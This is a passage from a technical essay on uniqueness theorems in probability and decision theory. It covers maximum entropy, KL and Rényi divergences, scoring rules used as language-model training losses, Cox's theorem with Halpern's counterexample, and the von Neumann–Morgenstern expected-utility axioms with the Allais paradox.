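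### Choosing a distribution from limited information

KL divergence also appears in a rule for changing one's mind. Someone starts with a distribution Q, learns a constraint such as an average, and moves to the distribution P that satisfies the constraint with the smallest D(P‖Q). If Q is uniform, this amounts to maximizing Shannon entropy. In 1980 Shore and Johnson set out to prove that no other rule is consistent. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, list their axioms for the uniform case:

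- The information leads to exactly one distribution.
- A change of variables does not affect the result.
- For two independent systems, it makes no difference whether one treats them separately or jointly.
- Information about separate groups of states can be handled group by group.
- Without any information, the result is the uniform distribution.

Uffink (1997, first published in 1995) found in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* that the uniqueness proofs were flawed or rested on unreasonably strong assumptions. The problem is in the third axiom, which, read literally, concerns systems known to be independent. Shore and Johnson's proof also applies it to systems about which the information is merely separate, and so assumes that two systems are independent whenever no information connects them.

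Without that extra assumption, the axioms allow maximizing

U_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. This is the Hill number of order q, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing the Rényi or Tsallis entropy of that order. The whole family survives because the U_q of two independent systems is the product of their separate values. Anyone who already knows that the systems are independent gets the same answer by maximizing jointly or separately.

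The choice of q matters when independence is in doubt. For the two alarms that each ring on 20% of days, Shannon entropy (order 1) gives a 4% chance that both ring, order 2 gives 0%, and order ½ gives 5.9%. Somazzi and Garlaschelli side with Uffink because, they say, no information about independence is available. But any answer must give some probability that both alarms ring, and 4% is the only one for which learning whether one rang doesn't change the probability that the other did. That is a good reason to make independence the default, but doing so adds an axiom, which singles out Shannon entropy just as the chain rule did. Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel found that relaxing the chain rule in the Shannon–Khinchin list also leads to Uffink's family.

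Physicists have argued instead over where the axioms apply. Steve Pressé and colleagues used them in 2013 to argue that maximizing nonadditive entropies builds bias into a model, and Tsallis replied that the axioms do not apply to many complex systems. Pressé and colleagues rejected his reasoning in *Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms"* (2015). This dispute does not affect Uffink's objection, which concerns whether the axioms imply Shannon entropy.

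Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose another axiom, that a uniform distribution should carry no information about q. The Rényi entropy of four equally likely states is log 4 for every q, but the Tsallis entropy is 0.75 at q = 2 and 2 at q = ½. Within Uffink's family, only the Rényi entropies satisfy the axiom. Somazzi and Garlaschelli leave q open so that data can determine it.

In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) aim to recover KL divergence, in three stages, from the single principle that restating a problem in an equivalent form should not change the inference. Their example is inferring how many people are in each room of a three-floor building.

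1. News about the first floor should not change the inferred numbers on the others. News about floor totals should have the same effect as if nobody had divided the floors into rooms, and the total alone should not affect how a floor's occupants divide among its rooms. These requirements lead to minimizing an f-divergence, Σ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ), where f is strictly convex.
2. Suppose there is separate information about the ratio of people in two rooms. If the floor's total then sharpens from "between 7 and 12" to 14, the inferred ratio should stay the same. This limits how f can respond to rescaling: f(xu) has to equal f(x) times one function of u, plus another function of u. Among strictly convex functions, only powers and −log behave this way, and they give the α-divergences.
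3. The same independence should hold after any positive reweighting, for example if each person counts in proportion to the rent of the room. Only KL divergence remains.

Trésor and colleagues also extend the result to continuous outcomes, whereas earlier theorems covered only finite sets. But the Rényi rules that Uffink defended pass every stage except the last, which corresponds to no Shore–Johnson axiom. Renaming the rooms plainly leaves the problem the same, but it is much less obvious that counting one tenant as three because the rent is higher does too. Someone who doubted that independence should be the default could reasonably doubt this axiom as well.

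### Divergences that add over independent data

Other theorems characterize measures of the difference between two distributions without mentioning a rule of inference. Two natural axioms are data processing and additivity. Data processing means that transforming both distributions in the same way, for instance by adding noise, never makes them easier to tell apart. Additivity means that the divergence for two independent experiments is the sum of the separate divergences. Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved that, for distributions whose probability ratios stay within fixed bounds, only mixtures of Rényi divergences satisfy both axioms:

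R_t(p‖q) = (1/(t − 1)) log Σ pᵢ^t qᵢ^(1−t)

A mixture can include different orders t and both directions, p relative to q and q relative to p. KL divergence is the limit as t approaches 1.

*All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) explains why the formula for a divergence contains a logarithm. Repeating an experiment n times raises the sum in the formula to the nth power, but additivity requires the divergence to be multiplied by n. Only a logarithm turns the nth power into a factor of n. The same holds for comparisons of several distributions, such as a model's behavior across demographic groups. Earlier work had characterized these comparisons, and Balsubramani adds an interpretation of their basic terms. Many of these terms measure how quickly it becomes unlikely, as the samples grow, that samples from all the distributions show the same frequencies.

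These axioms do not determine which distribution comes first in the divergence, and the order can matter as much as the choice of score. In the forecasting example, D(q‖p) is 0.154 for the cautious forecast and 0.100 for the overconfident one, while D(p‖q) ranks them in the opposite order.

Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, consider f-divergences whose values d₁ and d₂ for two independent experiments determine the value for both together. They prove that the combined value must be d₁ + d₂ + γd₁d₂ for some constant γ. The only such f-divergences are power divergences and combinations of KL divergence in its two directions.

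Cruz and colleagues' result also supports the log score. Under any scoring rule, the excess loss from forecasting q when the truth is p is a term that depends only on p, minus the expected score Σ pᵢ S(q, i), which is linear in p. On their list, only D(p‖q) and its multiples have that form. So anyone who wants the excess loss to be an f-divergence, and to combine over independent forecasts, must use the log score. This argument does not need locality, and it covers yes-or-no questions because the same f has to work for any number of outcomes.

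### Cross-entropy as a training loss

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that the expected loss is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. Training cannot change the entropy, so lowering the expected loss means lowering the divergence. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, which is called perplexity. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

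Every strictly proper score is optimized only by a model that matches the text's distribution exactly. A uniqueness theorem for the log score can therefore matter only because real models don't reach that optimum, or because some scores are easier to compute.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, attribute the log score's dominance to locality, meaning that the score depends only on the probability of the passage that occurred. A Brier score for a whole passage depends on the probability of every possible passage, and with 32,000 tokens there are more than 10²²⁵⁰ passages of 500 tokens. Locality is convenient here but not necessary, because Shao and colleagues also found that one can easily compute a Brier or spherical score for each token and add them up. A model already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary,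 and the sum is still strictly proper.

The log score is also additive, which is a smaller advantage. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of their log losses. The total is the same whether one scores the passage whole, word by word or letter by letter, as long as the model's distribution over passages is the same. A sum of Brier scores depends on how the text is divided.

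How a score weights errors can change which model looks better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) points out that a model with more wrong predictions can have the lower perplexity if its confidence is better calibrated. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time. Another gives it 0.6 eight times and 0.3 twice. Both always put the remaining probability on a single wrong token. The second model makes twice as many errors but has the lower perplexity, 1.9 against 2.5. The Brier score favors the first model, with an average penalty of 0.20 against 0.45.

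Such reversals seem to be uncommon among ordinary models. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) compares cross-entropy with BrierLM, a measure that applies the Brier score to runs of tokens and is higher for better models. Across models and stages of training, the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.966. BrierLM needs only samples from a model, because Σ qⱼ² is the probability that two independent samples agree, so it also works for models that do not provide explicit probabilities.

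### Experiments with other losses

Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models from scratch with three strictly proper scores. The log score learned fastest and gave the best final results on all three datasets, though the training settings came from earlier work that had used it. Starting with the log score and switching to another score late in training worked better. On English-to-German translation, a model trained only with the log score reached 27.61 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and finishing with the Brier or spherical score raised this to 28.01 or 28.07. For the larger LLaMA-7B, using the Brier score during instruction tuning raised BLEU from 25.42 to 29.15. When the smaller translation model switched to the Brier or spherical score, its log score got markedly worse while those scores and the translations improved, so the model evidently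 could not reach the optimum that all three scores share.

Another option is to keep locality and give up propriety. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied the losses (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability of the correct token. As α approaches 0 this becomes the log loss, and at α = 1 it is equivalent to −p. For α between 0 and 1, *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the ideal model is a sharpened version of the true distribution. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the best forecast is about (0.988, 0.012) with α = ½ and (1, 0) with α = 1.

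Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with both losses and measured the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | Typical probability of the correct token before training | Log loss | −p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.50 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

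The explanation is how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the correct token. The push is proportional to 1 − p for the log loss and p(1 − p) for −p, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push 100 times as strong from the log loss. On unfamiliar puzzles, nearly every correct token is unlikely at first, so the model learns almost nothing from −p. In mathematics, the model already knows a great deal, and an unlikely token in a worked solution is often just one way of phrasing it, so the log loss often pushes hard on wording. Ignoring tokens with probabilities below 0.2 raised the log loss's result in mathematics from 22.67 to 38.16, which supports this explanation. These results don't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which is about honest probabilities, because the tests only counted correct answers.

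Later training can also distort honest probabilities. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, training a model to earn a reward, such as human approval, concentrates its probability on preferred responses and makes it overconfident. But the reward can itself be a proper score. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using five strictly proper scores as rewards, and tested each version on 965 new yes-or-no questions. In their results, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the Brier penalty counts only the probability of "yes".

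| Reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |
| Logarithmic | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |

The log and Brier rewards each produced the best result on their own measure, but the differences between them were small. The main comparison used one training run per reward, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated both with three runs each, small differences in overall performance varied from run to run. They also limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the log penalty at 6.9 and removed some of what distinguishes it from the Brier penalty. Results with the Beta(8,8) reward differed more. This reward is also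 strictly proper, but it gives most of its weight to decision thresholds near 50% and very little to extreme ones, and the model trained with it had a log score only 0.005 better than the original model's.

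## Cox's theorem and the laws of probability

Grading a forecaster's probabilities with a scoring rule assumes that degrees of belief should be probabilities. The laws of probability clearly hold for frequencies, since the share of days with rain and the share without must add to 1. It is less clear why degrees of belief about a one-off question, such as whether Julius Caesar was left-handed, should obey the same laws. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the laws for such questions without using frequencies or bets, and he developed the argument further in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). The physicist E. T. Jaynes made the theorem famous as a proof that probability is the only consistent extension of logic to uncertain statements.

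### Cox's assumptions

Write (A | X) for the plausibility of a statement A given information X. Cox assumed three things about it.

1. Plausibility is a real number.
2. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, so (not A | X) = S(A | X) for some function S.
3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, so (A and B | X) = F((A | B, X), (B | X)) for some function F.

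For ordinary probabilities, S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox also needed regularity axioms. The original paper required S and F to be smooth, while later versions usually require F to be continuous and strictly increasing.

The third assumption uses a conditional plausibility because the separate plausibilities of A and B do not determine the plausibility of "A and B". On one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" are equally plausible, but "heads and heads" is as plausible as "heads", while "heads and tails" is impossible. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, considers nine combinations of quantities on which the plausibility of "A and B" might depend, and rules out five. The other four all include the two quantities that Cox used. Van Horn concedes that there is no completely compelling reason to choose the simplest of these four, but knows of nobody who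 objects to it.

### From "and" to multiplication

To find the plausibility of "A and B and C", we can treat either "B and C" or "A and B" as a single statement. Let x be the plausibility of A given B and C, y that of B given C, and z that of C. Both groupings must give the same answer, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

This condition is associativity. Aczél proved that every continuous, strictly increasing solution becomes multiplication when plausibilities are suitably rescaled. Without continuity, there are irregular solutions too. One can build the new scale by assigning ½ to some value a, ¼ to F(a, a), ⅛ to F(a, F(a, a)) and so on, then filling in the values between them. On this scale, the plausibility of "A and B" is the plausibility of B times that of A given B, which is the product rule.

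The result is therefore unique only up to a change of scale. Someone who states odds of 3 to 1 instead of a probability of 75% is using the same system on a different scale.

### From "not" to the sum rule

Now suppose that, on the new scale, rain has plausibility y and "rain and wind" has plausibility x. We can calculate the plausibility of rain without wind in two ways.

- Start with rain. The plausibility of wind given rain is x/y, so the answer is y S(x/y).
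- Start with "not both rain and wind", which has a plausibility of S(x). Every day without rain satisfies this condition, so the plausibility of no rain given the condition is S(y)/S(x). The answer is S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

The two answers must be equal:

y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x))

With y = 0.6, x = 0.2 and S(x) = 1 − x, the two calculations are 0.6 × ⅔ and 0.8 × ½, and both give 0.4. The regular solutions are S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m) for positive m. Raising every plausibility to the power m turns this into 1 − x and leaves the product rule intact. Since "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)", the rules for "and" and "not" together give the sum rule:

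p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper (2015) describe Cox's theorem as a representation theorem. It shows that plausibilities must combine like probabilities, but it does not determine, for example, the probability that Caesar was left-handed.

### A system with three grades

In 1990 Didier Dubois and Henri Prade pointed out that Cox's conditions on "and" and "not" also hold when F(x, y) = min(x, y) and S(x) = 1 − x. The simplest system of this kind assigns 0 to statements that the information rules out, 1 to statements that it establishes, and ½ to everything else. Before a die is rolled, this system assigns a plausibility of ½ to both "a six" and "more than one".

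These grades cannot be rescaled into probabilities. The plausibility is ½ for "a six", for "an even number", and for "a six" given "an even number". If ½ were rescaled to w, the product rule would require w = w × w, because every six is even. The only solutions are 0 and 1, which already represent "ruled out" and "established".

The seemingly technical requirement that F be strictly increasing excludes the three grades, which are a crude but usable way to reason about what is possible. They violate it because raising one value from ½ to 1 while the other stays at ½ leaves the smaller value at ½. Van Horn calls the requirement essential and reports that it matches many people's intuition, but not everyone's.

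### Halpern's twelve outcomes

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011, first published in 1999) that even a smooth, strictly increasing F is not enough. Cox's argument establishes associativity only for values of x, y and z that occur together as plausibilities of actual statements. With finitely many outcomes, there are only finitely many such triples.

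Halpern's example has twelve outcomes in four groups of three. Each group fixes one value of F. The first input is the plausibility of the group's first outcome given that one of its first two occurs, and the second is the plausibility that one of the first two occurs given that the outcome is in the group.

| Relative weights in the group | Value of F |
| --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
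| 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14, adjusted | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

Without the adjustment, the last value would also be 3/19. Halpern moves a tiny amount of plausibility, δ/19, from the last group's first outcome to its second, but only while all three outcomes in that group are still possible. Associativity now fails:

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

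F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

The failure of associativity does not give any statement two different plausibilities, because the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in the way the argument for associativity needs. But the plausibilities are not probabilities on another scale, because some associative F would then fit them, and none does. This is so even though S(x) = 1 − x in the example, the plausibilities of mutually exclusive events add up, and F can be infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for positive inputs.

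The adjustment can be arbitrarily small, and Halpern conjectures that everything satisfying smooth versions of Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to a probability. The conjecture does not concern the three grades. A bookmaker could exploit even a small mismatch, but that would be a betting argument for probability, not Cox's argument.

### The density condition

The mathematician Jeff Paris repaired the proof in 1994 by adding a density condition. It requires that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there are four events, each contained in the one before, such that the plausibility of each of the last three given its predecessor is as close as desired to the corresponding number. Associativity then holds for triples arbitrarily close to any x, y and z, and continuity extends it to all triples. The equation for S follows in a similar way.

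Terenin and Draper note that this condition excludes a pair of fair dice. The dice have 36 equally likely outcomes, so every conditional probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most 36, and none lies strictly between 0 and 1/36. Probability works for dice, but the repaired theorem doesn't apply to them when they are taken alone. This is awkward for Jaynes, because his published proof is incorrect as written and he insisted on starting from finite sets.

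Halpern's *Cox's Theorem Revisited* corrects a claim in the earlier paper, noting that Cox had seen the need for associativity at all values and had assumed it. Halpern thinks this makes the theorem less convincing, since a smooth associative F is already multiplication after a change of scale, whatever the numbers represent. The theorem also assumes the equation for S at values that never occur as plausibilities, which is hard to defend as natural.

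Halpern considers two other repairs more reasonable. One extends the set of outcomes, for example by adding tosses of a fair coin. The other applies a single notion of plausibility, with the same F and S, to every subject. Both still need a form of the density condition, but dice alone no longer have to satisfy it.

Van Horn defends this approach by comparing plausible reasoning to logic, which would be of little use if every subject needed new rules. Even a single proposition can have infinitely many plausibilities, depending on the information available. For example, if we know only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side varies smoothly with the triangle's proportions.

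Halpern's remaining objection is that density excludes any notion of belief that has only finitely many grades. But if F is strictly increasing, each additional independent coin toss makes it less plausible that every toss lands heads, so coin tosses alone produce infinitely many grades of belief. Anyone who wants finitely many should therefore reject either the coin tosses or strict increase, which is easier to doubt.

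Terenin and Draper replace density with the requirement that the axioms still hold when an experiment is repeated. This covers dice, because more rolls give finer probabilities. The requirement does not by itself exclude the three grades, which work equally well for repeated experiments.

### A theorem without real numbers

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, derives probability without assuming real numbers, S, F or density. The theorem has four requirements:

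- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Defining a new term does not change the plausibility of statements that don't use it.
- Irrelevant information does not change plausibilities.
- If A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

They imply that the plausibility of A given X corresponds to the fraction of the cases allowed by X in which A is true. A case specifies whether each basic statement is true or false. If we know only that there is rain or wind or both, there are three cases, and it rains in two of them, so the probability of rain is 2/3.

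The main idea of the proof is to introduce a new term for each case and restate the question using only these terms. This shows that plausibility can depend only on the number of favorable cases, k, and the total number, n. Adding an irrelevant statement that allows m cases multiplies both numbers by m, so k cases out of n must have the same plausibility as km out of nm. Any two fractions can therefore be given a common denominator, and by the strictness requirement, the one with the larger numerator is more plausible.

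Unlike Cox's theorem, this one determines the probabilities themselves, and it assigns them in a way that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected. If the color of each raven is a separate basic statement, then seeing 99 black ravens leaves the probability that the next one is black at ½. Van Horn replies that any background knowledge, such as a connection between the ravens' colors, belongs in X. He leaves open whether "soft" knowledge of tendencies can always be expressed this way.

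The strictness requirement again excludes the three grades, which satisfy the other three requirements. A commenter on Van Horn's post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* called strictness a strong assumption because it gives every logically possible world a nonzero probability. The reply was that there is no basis for giving a world a probability of 0 if the available information does not rule it out.

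### Whether one number is enough

Cox's first assumption, that a single number represents a degree of belief, excludes several rival theories. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, a person has one degree of belief in a statement and another in its negation, and both can be low when there is little evidence. Theories of imprecise probability use a range, such as 20% to 60%, or a whole set of probability distributions. Single numbers make any two statements comparable, but a range of 20% to 60% is neither clearly above nor clearly below one of 30% to 50%. The function S has a similar effect, since it makes belief in a statement determine belief in its negation.

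Shafer's example is whether there is life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about it might give "life" and "no life" probabilities of ½ each. But if the options are "life", "planets without life" and "no planets", equal probabilities give life only ⅓. Van Horn, crediting Jaynes, replies that the longer list adds the information that life requires planets. The 2017 theorem gives the same answers. With no information about how life and planets are related, there are four cases, two of them with life. Learning that life requires planets removes the case of life without planets, which leaves life in one of the three remaining cases.

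This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that one number can represent ignorance adequately. Van Horn argues for one number on practical grounds, because it is simpler than two and works with the standard rule of maximizing expected utility. He also acknowledges that Bayesians have not agreed on how to choose probabilities that represent ignorance.

The 2017 theorem does not assume that plausibility is a single number, but its strictness requirement still excludes Shafer's treatment of ignorance. Without any evidence, a belief function assigns degree of belief 0 to "there is life", to "there are planets", and to their negations. It treats every other open statement the same way, so it amounts to the three grades, with ½ meaning "no evidence either way". But if life requires planets and planets do not require life, strictness makes "there are planets" more plausible than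 "there is life". That is right if plausibility reflects the range of cases in which a statement would be true, but much less clearly right if it measures how much evidence supports the statement.

The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects to a different assumption, that every statement is either true or false. The derivation uses this assumption when it treats "not not A" as equivalent to A, which fails in some non-classical logics. Van Horn's 2003 guide excludes vague statements such as "Jim is tall", though it allows "Mary said that Jim is tall". The 2017 theorem also assumes classical logic. Colyvan's objection therefore limits the theorems to questions with definite answers.

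### Citations of the theorem in 2026

Many researchers still cite Cox's theorem as proof that the laws of probability are unique. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, write that Bayesian probability "has been mathematically proven as the unique, consistent approach for inference under uncertainty". They list Cox's assumptions as that degrees of belief are real numbers, that they agree with classical logic when everything is certain, and that equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result. The three grades satisfy all of these assumptions.

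*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies Cox's theorem to legal proof, where one theory holds that courts compare the plausibility of competing explanations. The paper concludes that probability is the only coherent way to make these comparisons. But the theorem assumes that single numbers can represent the strength of a legal case, which is part of what needs to be shown. *A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (2026) depends less on the theorem, because it starts from Jaynes's version but notes that the same rules follow from the standard axioms of probability.

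Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, instead uses Cox-style axioms to compare probability with possibility theory, in which the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B. Jah requires F only to be non-decreasing. If F returns the smaller of its inputs, the result is supposed to be possibility theory. If F multiplies them, the result is probability, provided we also assume that the plausibilities of mutually exclusive statements add up.

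The choice of F matters in this way, but Jah's derivation of possibility theory fails because it replaces the conditional plausibility in F with an unconditional one. The derivation implies that "rain or no rain" is only as plausible as the larger of a and 1 − a, where a is the plausibility of rain. Since "rain or no rain" is certain, a would have to be 0 or 1. Actual possibility theory avoids this problem by allowing rain and no rain both to have a possibility of 1. The possibility of a statement therefore does not determine that of its negation, which violates Cox's assumption about S.

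*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) gives possibility theory its own uniqueness theorem, for updating on evidence when there are at least three hypotheses. Its axioms closely follow ones that others had used for Bayesian updating. The only rule that satisfies them multiplies each hypothesis's possibility by exp(−w × loss), where the loss measures how badly the hypothesis fits the evidence, and then rescales the results so that the largest is 1. For example, if three hypotheses have possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the evidence multiplies them by 0.2, 0.8 and 1, the results are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Bayesian updating would use the same multiplication but rescale the results to add up to 1, giving 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The axioms don't determine the positive constant w, which sets how strongly evidence counts.

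## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and expected utility

The laws of probability constrain degrees of belief but do not determine which gamble to take. Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any preferences satisfying four axioms rank gambles this way for some assignment of utilities. Their result is a representation theorem, so two people can satisfy the axioms and still have different utilities.

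The candidate class contains every way of comparing lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the axioms in roughly this form:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
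3. Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
4. vNM independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

### Building the utilities

Suppose outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C. We assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If that gamble has a 70% chance of A, B gets a utility of 0.7.

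Now compare two lotteries. One gives B with probability 60% and C otherwise, and the other gives A with probability 40% and C otherwise. Since B and the 70% chance of A are equally good, vNM independence lets the agent replace B with that chance in the first lottery. The first lottery is then as good as a 42% chance of A, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. This is better than the second lottery's 40% chance, again by vNM independence, because the two differ only in a 2% portion that gives A in one and C in the other.

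The same replacement reduces any lottery to a single probability of getting A. A lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities because each utility is a probability of getting A, and the probabilities of getting A through the different outcomes add up.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) states the theorem in Lean and uses the computer to check that the utilities exist and are unique. But the paper's printed continuity axiom is too strong. It requires some mixture of the best lottery A and the worst lottery C to be strictly better than the middle lottery B, even when B ties with A. That mixture would then be better than A itself, which vNM independence forbids, so only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the printed axioms. The axiom is easy to fix by requiring B to be strictly worse than A and strictly better than C, but the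 error shows that a correct proof can start from axioms that don't mean what was intended.

The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If A had a utility of 100 and C a utility of 20, B would have 76, and every preference would stay the same. Utilities are therefore unique only up to the choice of unit and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. B lies 70% of the way from C to A on every such scale, but saying that B is twice as good as another outcome has no meaning, because ratios change with the zero point. The theorem also provides no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

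Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate" (quoted in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, Royden, Suppes and Walsh, 1959). So the theorem does not start with a known quantity, such as happiness, and prove that people should average it. An older argument did. It relied on the fact that the average result over many independent gambles approaches the expected value, so maximizing expected value does best in the long run. This would be an operational result, but it assumes that the utilities from separate gambles add up, as money does, and the four axioms don't guarantee that.

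### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is easy to doubt even as an ideal. Someone might have no preference between a military career and the priesthood, and still have none after the military salary rises slightly. That person cannot be indifferent between the two, because the raise would then break the tie.

In the example with three outcomes, suppose the agent prefers B to any chance of A below 60%, prefers any chance above 80% to B, and has no preference in between. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of the theory for such agents. A single utility function can still match all their preferences. For example, assigning B a utility of 0.7 fits every preference this agent has, but it also ranks B above a 65% chance of A, although the agent has no preference between them.

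A set of utility functions avoids this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that the other standard axioms imply that such a set exists, under a condition on the prizes that any finite list meets. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Here the set includes functions giving B every utility from 0.6 to 0.8. The functions with the two end values would represent the same preferences on their own, so the set is unique only up to additions and removals that leave the preferences unchanged.

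Continuity needs more care without completeness. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that a theorem in his 1962 paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger Archimedean axiom replaces the original one.

A set of utility functions also doesn't settle how to choose. Aumann suggested allowing any option unless the agent prefers some particular alternative to it. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed only options that are best according to at least one utility function in the set. Suppose the options are B for certain, a 70% chance of A (otherwise C), and a lottery with a 50% chance of B and a 34% chance of A (otherwise C). Aumann's rule allows the third option, because it is better than B if B's utility is 0.6 and better than the 70% chance of A if B's utility is 0.8. Levi's rule excludes it, because no utility for B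 makes it the best of the three. Levi's rule looks better here, because tossing a coin between the first two options gives a 50% chance of B and a 35% chance of A, which is better than the third option whatever B's utility is.

Transitivity can also be dropped. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, start from vNM independence alone and add the other properties one at a time. Even without those properties, the preferences have a kind of expected utility representation, which uses groups of utility functions instead of a single one. A simple example is a committee of three that votes by majority, whose members each maximize expected utility and rank outcomes X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. The committee's preferences are complete and satisfy vNM independence, but they are intransitive, because it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Without continuity,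 an agent can treat one outcome as infinitely more important than another.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that seem reasonable but that no expected utility maximizer could make. We can present them as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
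| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it guarantees a million dollars, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10% chance of winning is almost as good as 11% and the prize is much larger. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

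u₁ > 0.01 u₀ + 0.10 u₅ + 0.89 u₁, so 0.11 u₁ > 0.01 u₀ + 0.10 u₅

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means that

0.90 u₀ + 0.10 u₅ > 0.11 u₁ + 0.89 u₀, so 0.01 u₀ + 0.10 u₅ > 0.11 u₁

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each pair both gambles pay the same on those tickets. The vNM independence axiom therefore requires the same choice in both pairs.

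Rank-dependent theories allow both choices. The economist John Quiggin proposed one in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak generalized it in 2013 as risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and then adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of xᵢ or better) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

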